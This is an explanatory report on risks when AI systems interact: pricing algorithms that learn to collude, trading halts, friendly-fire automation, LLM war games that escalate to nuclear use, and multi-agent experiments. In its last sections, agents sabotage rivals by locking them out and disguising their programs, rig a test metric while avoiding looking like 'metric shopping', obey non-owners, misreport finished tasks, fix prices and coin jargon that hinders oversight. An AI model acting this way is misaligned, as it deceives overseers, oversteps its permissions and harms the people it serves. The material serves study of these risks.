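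In a 2020 working-paper version, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted it but rose by 28% if both did, which would take a margin of 10 cents a litre to almost 13.

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction or savings in staff time, because a single adopter, or a station without competitors, should benefit from those too. Assad and colleagues also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit gradual learning. The algorithms in Calvano's simulation would need far longer than a year if they changed prices once a day, but German stations change prices many times a day, and commercial software may learn faster than a basic Q-learning program.

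The study's evidence is still indirect. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not inspect how it worked, so they could not show that one station's algorithm punished another's price cuts. Both stations might also have used the same supplier, in which case the higher margins could come from similar software rather than from separate systems learning to cooperate.

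### AI traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether similar collusion could arise in share trading. Their simulation had two AI traders that knew an asset's true value, investors who traded for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who set the price. Colluding in this market means trading less aggressively, because a trader that buys heavily on good news raises the price both must pay.

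Suppose a share is worth $13 but trades at $10, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. If two informed traders compete, each buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $12, and each makes $1,000. If they hold back and buy 750 each, the price rises only to $11.50, and each makes $1,125. But either could make more by buying 1,125 shares while the other buys 750, so something has to keep them both from buying more. Holding back also leaves the price further from the share's true value, which makes the market less useful to everyone else.

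Dou and colleagues found two ways in which Q-learning traders learned to trade less aggressively. In the first, few random trades disturbed the price and many investors ignored short-term news, so the algorithms could use the last price to detect aggressive trading. They traded cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one. As in Calvano's market, both traders held back because aggressive trading would lead to a costly period of competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

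In noisier markets, prices no longer revealed who had traded aggressively, but the algorithms still held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an algorithm places a large order and loses money because other investors happened to push the price the wrong way. It gives large orders a low value and stops placing them, so it never corrects that estimate. If it is lucky instead, it keeps placing large orders until more typical results correct its estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both traders become too cautious.

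Calvano and colleagues would probably not call the second pattern collusion, because they reserve the word for strategies that reward cooperation and punish cheating. They also expect firms to discard algorithms that miss obvious profits. Dou and colleagues reply that if one trader adopted a better algorithm, its rivals would upgrade too, until nobody made much profit, so all of them might stick with basic ones. That depends on firms resisting the urge to upgrade first, but trading firms have long spent heavily to get ahead of each other.

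In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financier Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling either case collusion. He argues that traders cannot collude without an agreement or intent, both of which the study rules out. The label makes no difference to investors who get a worse price, but it matters more in court because, as Dou and colleagues point out, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. Regulators could therefore find the same harm that an illegal cartel causes without being able to charge anyone.

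The simulated traders needed about 20 million to 50 billion rounds of practice, even more than Calvano's sellers. At one round per millisecond, that would take between just under six hours and about 19 months, but real markets do not provide feedback that quickly. Each simulated round involved a new asset whose true value became known at the end, while a real trader may wait months to learn what a company is worth. The experiments, which Dou and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, cannot show how often real trading systems behave this way.

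The objection that algorithms need long practice is weaker for AI agents built on language models, which have general knowledge of prices and competition before they enter a market. PYMNTS's *AI Agents and Collusion* (July 2026) described companies as adopting such agents rapidly. Researchers have begun to test them in simulated markets, including a pricing game with Anthropic's model Claude, but these tests are also laboratory evidence.

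### What trading safeguards depend on

Finance developed its safeguards against runaway algorithms largely in response to accidents. Trading halts stop a market after an unusually large price move. Pre-trade limits block orders that are too large or too risky, and American brokers must apply them before a customer's order reaches an exchange. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. European Union rules in force since 2018 require trading firms to have a kill switch and test their algorithms before using them.

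These measures deal with different failures. A kill switch works well when one firm's software malfunctions and the firm notices, but on 6 May 2010 no single firm's software was obviously broken. Limits on order size would not have helped much either, because the average E-mini trade that day was only about five contracts. The fast traders' software would probably have passed tests of individual algorithms, since it behaved much as it had on the previous days.

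The halt worked because nobody had to identify who or what had caused the crash first. The SEC told Congress in May 2010 that it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares while it investigated the cause. Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’* describes the first version, which would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes. About 30 S&P 500 shares had fallen that fast on 6 May.

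Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses over taxes or fees on fast trading. During a pause, nobody gains by acting a millisecond before the others, and the auction that follows matches buyers and sellers at one price. But the 2010 pause is only one case, and prices might have recovered soon without it. CME Group, which has an interest in promoting its own safeguard, told Congress that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while share prices continued to drop steeply. The comparison supports its claim that the pause helped, but also shows the pause's main limitation. The E-mini traded only on CME's platform, so one computer could halt all trading in it, whereas American shares traded on many platforms, none of which had an equivalent pause.

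A halt therefore needs an authority that covers all the places where the systems interact. CME later extended its controls to related products. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains that a sudden move in a leading share-index future can pause a whole group of futures and their related options. CME can do this because it runs all those markets. For shares on competing exchanges, the SEC had to bring the exchanges together.

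A trading halt that makes sense for one security can also remove information that people need to trade another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund reliably while some of its shares were not trading.

Trading halts would not detect the collusion in Calvano's or Dou's simulations, because halts are triggered by sudden price moves and successful collusion keeps prices from moving as much as they should. Detecting it requires comparing actual prices with what they would have been under competition, which took Assad and colleagues years even with detailed data.

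### Supervisors' warnings about AI

Financial authorities have begun to plan for trading systems that learn. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that such systems might learn that market stress creates opportunities for profit, and act to make stress more likely. They might also collude without their human managers intending or knowing about it. The committee was also concerned that many firms could take similar positions and then all sell at once.

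In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient but possibly more volatile under stress, and advised authorities to consider new trading halts. Neither institution based its warnings on a crash that AI agents had caused.

It may be hard to tell whether an AI agent has contributed to a market crash. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. European rules require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but not whether it learns from experience or which AI model it uses. Investigators could reconstruct a future crash trade by trade, as they did in 2010, but they would need the firms' own records to find out why an AI agent sold.

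## Could military AI systems start or widen a fight nobody ordered?

Military systems can start an unintended fight by attacking their own side or by reacting to an opponent's systems faster than commanders can intervene. Friendly fire involving automated weapons has killed people, although the best-documented cases date from 2003 and involve older automation. The evidence on escalation between opponents comes from war games and simulations.

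### Patriot missiles against friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army and its allies used Patriot, a system that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriot interceptors hit an American F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

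The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, found that each incident involved a complex chain of failures, often with too little data to establish the exact cause. It still identified several weaknesses, including the very poor performance of Mode IV, the system that was supposed to let friendly aircraft answer a coded radio challenge. Britain's Ministry of Defence linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's own identification equipment. It also criticised the inexperienced American troops for relying heavily on technology while lacking equipment that could have helped them recognise the plane.

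Patriot was also poorly connected to other air defence systems, such as AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships. The board wrote that the links these systems needed to share data and match up their targets did not exist, although people tended to assume the systems were doing both. A radar plane might therefore have tracked a friendly aircraft on its way home while the Patriot crew saw only a fast object coming towards them.

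The third weakness was that Patriot's design did not suit the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software, which makes sense during a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real missiles, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time. The actual rate was lower but still serious. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, which matches two aircraft among 11 targets.

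Separate development explains part of this. Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft, which was a fault in one system, but better links to other radars would have given the crews a chance to catch the mistake. The board recommended fixing Mode IV, connecting the systems and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft, which different systems can follow without sharing software.

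### Drone boats in US Navy tests

More recent failures occurred during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats off California. In an August 2025 investigation, Reuters reported that a boat had stalled the month before in a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous vessels. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the side of the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) calls the collision apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

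A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The person did not specify the human errors, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but did not say whether that software had contributed to the accidents. L3Harris defended its product.

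A boat should avoid a drifting hull whoever made it, so the builders' rivalry does not make the collision a failure of coordination between them. If the anonymous account is right, the more important mismatch was inside the boats, between the onboard systems and control software from an outside supplier. Engineers can fix that interface problem because both suppliers work for the same customer.

### The flash war argument

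Opposing forces have no common customer or commander. The idea of a "flash war" extends the flash crash of 2010 to combat between them.

Suppose two countries send uncrewed patrol boats to a disputed reef. Country A's boat switches on its targeting radar when a foreign boat comes within a mile. Country B's boat jams any targeting radar pointed at it. A's boat treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Officers on each side might consider their own rules defensive, and both boats follow them correctly. If each step takes two seconds, the first shot comes within six seconds. A commander who needs three minutes to understand the situation is too late to prevent it, and other boats may have joined in by then.

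Either country could require a person to approve every shot, but the side that waits may lose its boat. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that this pressure could lead armed forces to give up control they would rather keep. Minor accidents could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervened. CNAS adds that a human can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system just follows its programming. Language models can now interpret broad instructions, so this contrast is weaker than it was in 2021, but it still applies to a boat with fixed rules.

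Military AI systems are comparable to trading systems in speed, but not in how easily they can be stopped. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of a trading halt. No organisation has the control over two hostile armed forces that CME had over E-mini trading.

The comparison is weaker for physical fighting. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of contracts in a second, but a boat has to travel and eventually runs out of ammunition. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that logistics limit physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. The two patrol boats might sink each other within seconds, but turning that skirmish into a war would probably take hours or days and many human decisions.

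In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. Exchanges could cancel the flash crash's most extreme trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, and the deaths may give leaders a reason to retaliate even after they learn that nobody ordered the attack.

Defense One (2015) offers a case for keeping people involved. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite warning of an American missile attack, suspected a malfunction and did not alert his superiors. The article calls a person in this role a "human circuit breaker". But Petrov's judgement worked because he doubted the warning system, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs.

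### War games with human players

In 2020 the research organisation RAND reported on a war game in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Such a signal works by making it harder to back down, so it can both impress an opponent and raise the risk of an accident. RAND called its report exploratory, and one game without a comparison group cannot show how much of the escalation the machines caused.

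*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, objects that claims about flash wars rested on scenarios and illustrative games, not on tests of a hypothesis. In early 2023 CSIS ran a randomised experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a country whose ally was under attack from a nuclear-armed rival. Only one of the two groups received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance.

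In the opening round, players chose three responses from 24 options, ranging from diplomacy to military action. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure.

This is useful evidence about how officials react to a rival's AI, although a sample of 29 could easily miss a moderate effect. It provides little evidence about flash wars, because no AI system made a decision in the game and players had time to talk. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning systems would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack, but the game's fixed script could not produce that kind of misreading.

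### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. Each simulation covered 14 days, and one model played all eight countries. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from disarmament to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

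The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. A country that took one de-escalating action and made one non-nuclear attack in a day would score 26. No model's scores showed a statistically significant decline over the simulation, and GPT-3.5's average score more than doubled even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear actions made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's choices in that scenario, but with eight countries acting for two weeks, that meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions.

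These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept. Some of the countries also had conflicting goals from the start. But every country in a simulation ran on the same model, so the escalation cannot have come from combining different companies' systems.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

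In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted newer models against each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was accidental.

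At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level:

| | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
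| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war. Those two games come closest to a war nobody ordered, though GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one accident was enough.

The models never used any of the eight options for concessions or surrender. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 was so cautious in games without a deadline that it lost all of them, but in games with one it escalated sharply and won 75%. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this escalation.

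Differences between the models do not fully explain the escalation. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic strikes, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. But in another scenario, two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear strikes, and the game ended within seven turns. When both sides use the same model, the outcome therefore depends on the model and perhaps on the scenario.

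Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The models were supposed to win games in which conceding meant giving up ground, and some prompts warned that an opportunity might not return. A real leader, unlike the models, would also have to live with the consequences of a nuclear strike.

Later research found much more restraint in single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions eight models would recommend in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording. It repeated each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8–22%.

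Several things could explain the gap between these results and Payne's. Jensen's models faced no live opponent and had no game to win. Small risks also add up over a long crisis. If each decision carried an independent 1% chance of a nuclear strike, 30 decisions would carry a 26% chance of at least one strike.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore get very different advice from the same model on the same question. The advice can also change with the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one decision in a fictional conflict and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned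 in Japanese instead of English.

These experiments are more informative about AI advisers than about weapons. A Patriot battery classifies radar tracks and a drone boat steers, but neither chooses a country's strategy from a list of options. The simulations also proceed in turns, so they cannot test the flash war argument's central claim that machines would act faster than their commanders could respond. RAND's game included machine speed, but people played both sides. A proper test would need separately built systems that react to each other in real time, with human commanders who can try to stop them.

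### Escalation between cyber agents

Cyber conflict avoids many of the physical limits that slow a war at sea. A 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes how two countries' AI agents might escalate. One agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the other country's networks, while the other learns that striking back protects those networks better than blocking attacks. Each improvement leads the opposing agent to become more aggressive, and the attacks may eventually damage something outside the networks, such as a power supply.

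The SIPRI essay, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, presents this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. It cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent, but the trading programs in that crash followed fixed strategies, whereas the agents in this scenario learn to attack. The scenario is plausible because both agents would be doing what their governments wanted, but it depends on how much freedom each government gives its agent. An agent that is allowed to block intrusions but not to enter foreign networks cannot learn to strike back.

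SIPRI points out that AI companies mostly test their own agents, and that no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. It proposes neutral test environments and common norms of behaviour. Both could help with commercial agents, but a country is unlikely to test its secret cyber weapons with its rivals. Norms are more realistic for those weapons, since a government can keep secret how its agents work and still promise not to let them attack hospitals.

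### Human control and its limits

Armed forces have reasons to prevent an unordered fight. Commanders cannot plan around unpredictable weapons, and CNAS notes that military organisations have a strong interest in reliable equipment and have established procedures for testing it. The drone-boat accidents partly support this view, because the faults appeared in tests rather than in combat. CSIS argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

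But testing helps only if someone acts on the results. Mode IV had performed badly in many training exercises before the invasion of Iraq, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. CNAS warns that countries may cut testing short if they think their rivals are about to deploy a new system, especially just before or during a war.

Official commitments to human control are strongest for nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed this principle. These commitments cover the final decision, but an AI system could still influence it by misreading a radar signal or recommending a threat.

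The rules for other weapons are looser. A US Defense Department directive, reissued in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but had not agreed on a binding treaty by the end of 2025.

Rivals can agree on narrower rules without trusting each other or sharing their software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to help avoid miscalculation between their navies. CNAS proposes similar measures for AI, such as notifying other countries about AI-enabled systems. In the example of the disputed reef, the two countries could agree not to use targeting radar within five miles of it. A's boat would then keep its radar off, so B's boat would have nothing to jam, and the events that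 led to the first shot would not start.

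## How do AI agents behave when their instructions conflict?

AI agents can clash over ordinary office work as well as in war games. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own computer and was told to convert the same Python program into a different language. The program ran on a fourth computer that all three could control, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic gave them four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

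The instructions were incompatible because only one version of the program could be in use at a time. Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. Agents locked each other out of the shared computer, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. A fight like this can start with a modest precaution, such as each agent leaving a small program running that reinstalls its own version whenever another one appears. The three programs would replace each other's versions indefinitely, and the first agent to switch its program off would lose.

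Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. According to the software company Hyrax, 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of those with Opus 4.6, both older models, ended by force, and dozens more never settled.

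The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related model Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force more quickly. On a company's real computer, an hour of sabotage might do lasting damage even if the agents later resolved their conflict.

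### What a truce leaves undecided

In many of the truces, the agents wrote apologies, removed their sabotage, explained that they had received conflicting instructions and asked a person to decide. This is probably the best available outcome, since the agents could not have determined from anything on the shared computer which language was right.

In several runs, however, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by testing which version of the program performed best. The agent told to use Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and stopped following their instructions.

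Suppose three departments of one company had each assigned an agent to the job. Two departments would find that their agents had abandoned it after a contest that no department had approved. The fastest version might also be the least useful if the company's engineers didn't know Rust. A truce between agents ends the sabotage but does not resolve the disagreement between the people they work for.

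### A flooded queue and matching prices

Agents can also get in each other's way when their instructions are identical. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that each contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. It would not take many agents to produce that many requests, since 30 programs working at that rate would send them in about 45 minutes.

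Each agent had a reason to request capacity more often, because a slower agent could lose its place to a faster one. But the extra requests could not create more capacity. The AI assistants that reserve every restaurant in town create the same problem. A limit on how often each agent may ask would prevent the excess requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

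Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents' similarity. Agents with the same model, software and information tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of the work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other adopted the same strategy, as some decision theorists would expect of copies, but they all defected at once, which lowered everyone's score.

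Similarity can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave each the same wholesale cost and told it to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

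Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence is stronger for the first. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because competition can also drive every seller to the same price. If the wholesale cost is $10, five sellers who all charge $10.01 are competing, while five who all charge $15 probably are not. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matching prices were. It also does not report whether the agents punished a seller that undercut them, which is how Calvano and colleagues tested simpler pricing algorithms for collusion.

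### Agents that share a goal

Some of Anthropic's experiments gave agents a common task, which makes it easier to separate miscoordination from conflict. The agents did well when the work divided easily. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. These totals are not directly comparable, because the group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws per unit of computing.

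Work that depended on other agents' work was harder. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most never became part of it, often because they clashed with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

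Agents with a common goal can also fail to share what they know. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that every agent knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Human groups make the same mistake when they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

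### Requests from people who are not the owner

One agent can also receive conflicting instructions from different people. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, memory and computers (*Agents of Chaos*). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. They found at least ten significant security breaches, including agents obeying people who had no authority over them, disclosing sensitive information or reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

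In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent, called Ash, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash did not reveal the password but did reveal that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email program and did so after the researcher approved twice. Ash lost access to its mail because of a request from someone other than its owner, and it never properly checked that the secret was gone.

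Ash's case should have been easier to resolve than the conflicting orders at Überlingen, because Ash's owner had clear authority over it and Ash could have asked the owner before doing anything so drastic.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures were possible and did not try to measure how often they occur. They gave each agent unrestricted access to its own computer and ignored the agent software's security advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, but the two groups were on different chat servers. Agents on the same server shared a model, so the study is only weak evidence about how different developers' agents interact.

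Unlike the agents in Anthropic's conversion test, these agents rarely acted without a human prompt, and they asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. Opus 4.6 took part in both studies. It joined in an hours-long fight over a computer in Anthropic's test but mostly waited for directions in this one, so the task and the surrounding software seem to affect an agent's behavior a great deal.

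### Mixing models from different developers

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tests the mixing of models more directly. It ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four of the towns each used a single, different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had to earn energy to survive and could vote on new laws. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents' more than 120 tools included ones for all three.

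The researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds AI agents for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification (mathematical proof that software follows set rules), according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The company therefore has an interest in showing that existing safeguards are not enough.

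The table combines figures from the paper and from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account. The last two columns show what percentage of each model's actions were crimes:

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes in its own town | Crime rate in its own town | Crime rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
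| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The paper's figures show that the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and that one agent committed all three. Emergence AI emphasised that Claude agents had been peaceful in their own town and turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one, but this change was small. Grok's crime rate changed more, falling by about nine tenths.

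The paper's breakdown lists 237 crimes in the mixed town. If each model had kept the crime rate from its own town, the same number of actions would have produced about 385. On this count, mixing the models went with less crime, not more. (The company's account gives a total of 352 for the mixed town, perhaps because it counts more kinds of action.)

Even this comparison is weak, because the mixed town had only two or three agents per model, so one unusual agent can change the result. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the town's crimes. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, but the third Gemini agent did so in only 0.6%. Grok's high rate in its own town also comes from just four days, after which all ten agents were dead.

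Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation, from the company's account, is that seven of the ten agents had died by then, including Mira, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Akkil and colleagues report one typical run for each town, using cheaper models than the developers' best. They say other runs followed the same broad pattern with different numbers, and they do not treat the results as proof of what caused the agents' behaviour.

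A second simulation in September 2026 used newer models and added shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley counts seven simulated worlds, but Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight, as does La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, which reports that one world mixed the models.

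The agents in several worlds developed their own jargon. La Nación reports that the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, about 50% in the GPT world and more than 40% in the Claude world. Agents in the mixed world also coined terms, and used one of them, "cold read", 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute. Agents from different developers can evidently agree on a convention without their designers' help, and this one sounds useful. Jargon could still make the agents harder for people to supervise. Mixing models cannot be its only cause, because it also appeared in worlds where every agent used the same model.

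### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

An older case shows how easily researchers can mistake routine activity for conflict. Volunteers have long written bots, which are programs that make repetitive edits to Wikipedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues studied ten years of reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier edit. Over the decade, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The study became well known as evidence that even simple, well-meant programs can end up in long conflicts.

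Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined the same kind of data but also considered what the bots were doing and why. They found that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. Suppose the title "Auto" sends readers to an article called "Car". When an editor renames the article "Automobile", a bot updates the link. If editors later change the name back, another bot restores the old link. The second bot has reverted the first, but both did their jobs and readers always reached the right page. In a simple count of reverts, this looks the same as a conflict between two bots over where the link should lead.

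Researchers who study AI agents face the same difficulty. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' messages for deception, then compared its findings with the simulation's records. In the mixed town, only 12 of the 28 cases the model flagged were actual deception. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson.

Counting crimes can also miss harm. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had run out of credits and needed help when records showed it still had some.

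Anthropic's conversion test is less open to this objection because its researchers had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. An agent that disguises its program and writes that it is doing so to avoid a rival is not carrying out routine maintenance. The 2.4 million requests in the queue experiment are more ambiguous. An administrator who saw only the traffic might mistake them for an attack, though every agent was just trying to submit its own jobs.

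### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Wide permissions made much of the damage possible. The agents in Anthropic's conversion test could change each other's access to the shared computer. If only one agent had been able to install new versions, their instructions would still have conflicted, but most of the sabotage would have been impossible. The simulated town had the same problem, because its designers banned arson but left the tool for it available. Akkil and colleagues recommend having software block forbidden actions, because an agent may disregard a written rule. Many companies already restrict what staff can change on important computers, and those that do the same for agents should see fewer of these failures.

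The tasks were also unusual, because a company would not knowingly send three agents to convert one program into three languages. It might do so by accident if two teams gave their agents instructions without telling each other. Anthropic says behaviour it had observed in real use inspired the test, but does not say how often that behaviour occurred. The experiment also ran for four hours without human intervention. A person who checked the shared computer after ten minutes could have chosen a language and ended the dispute.

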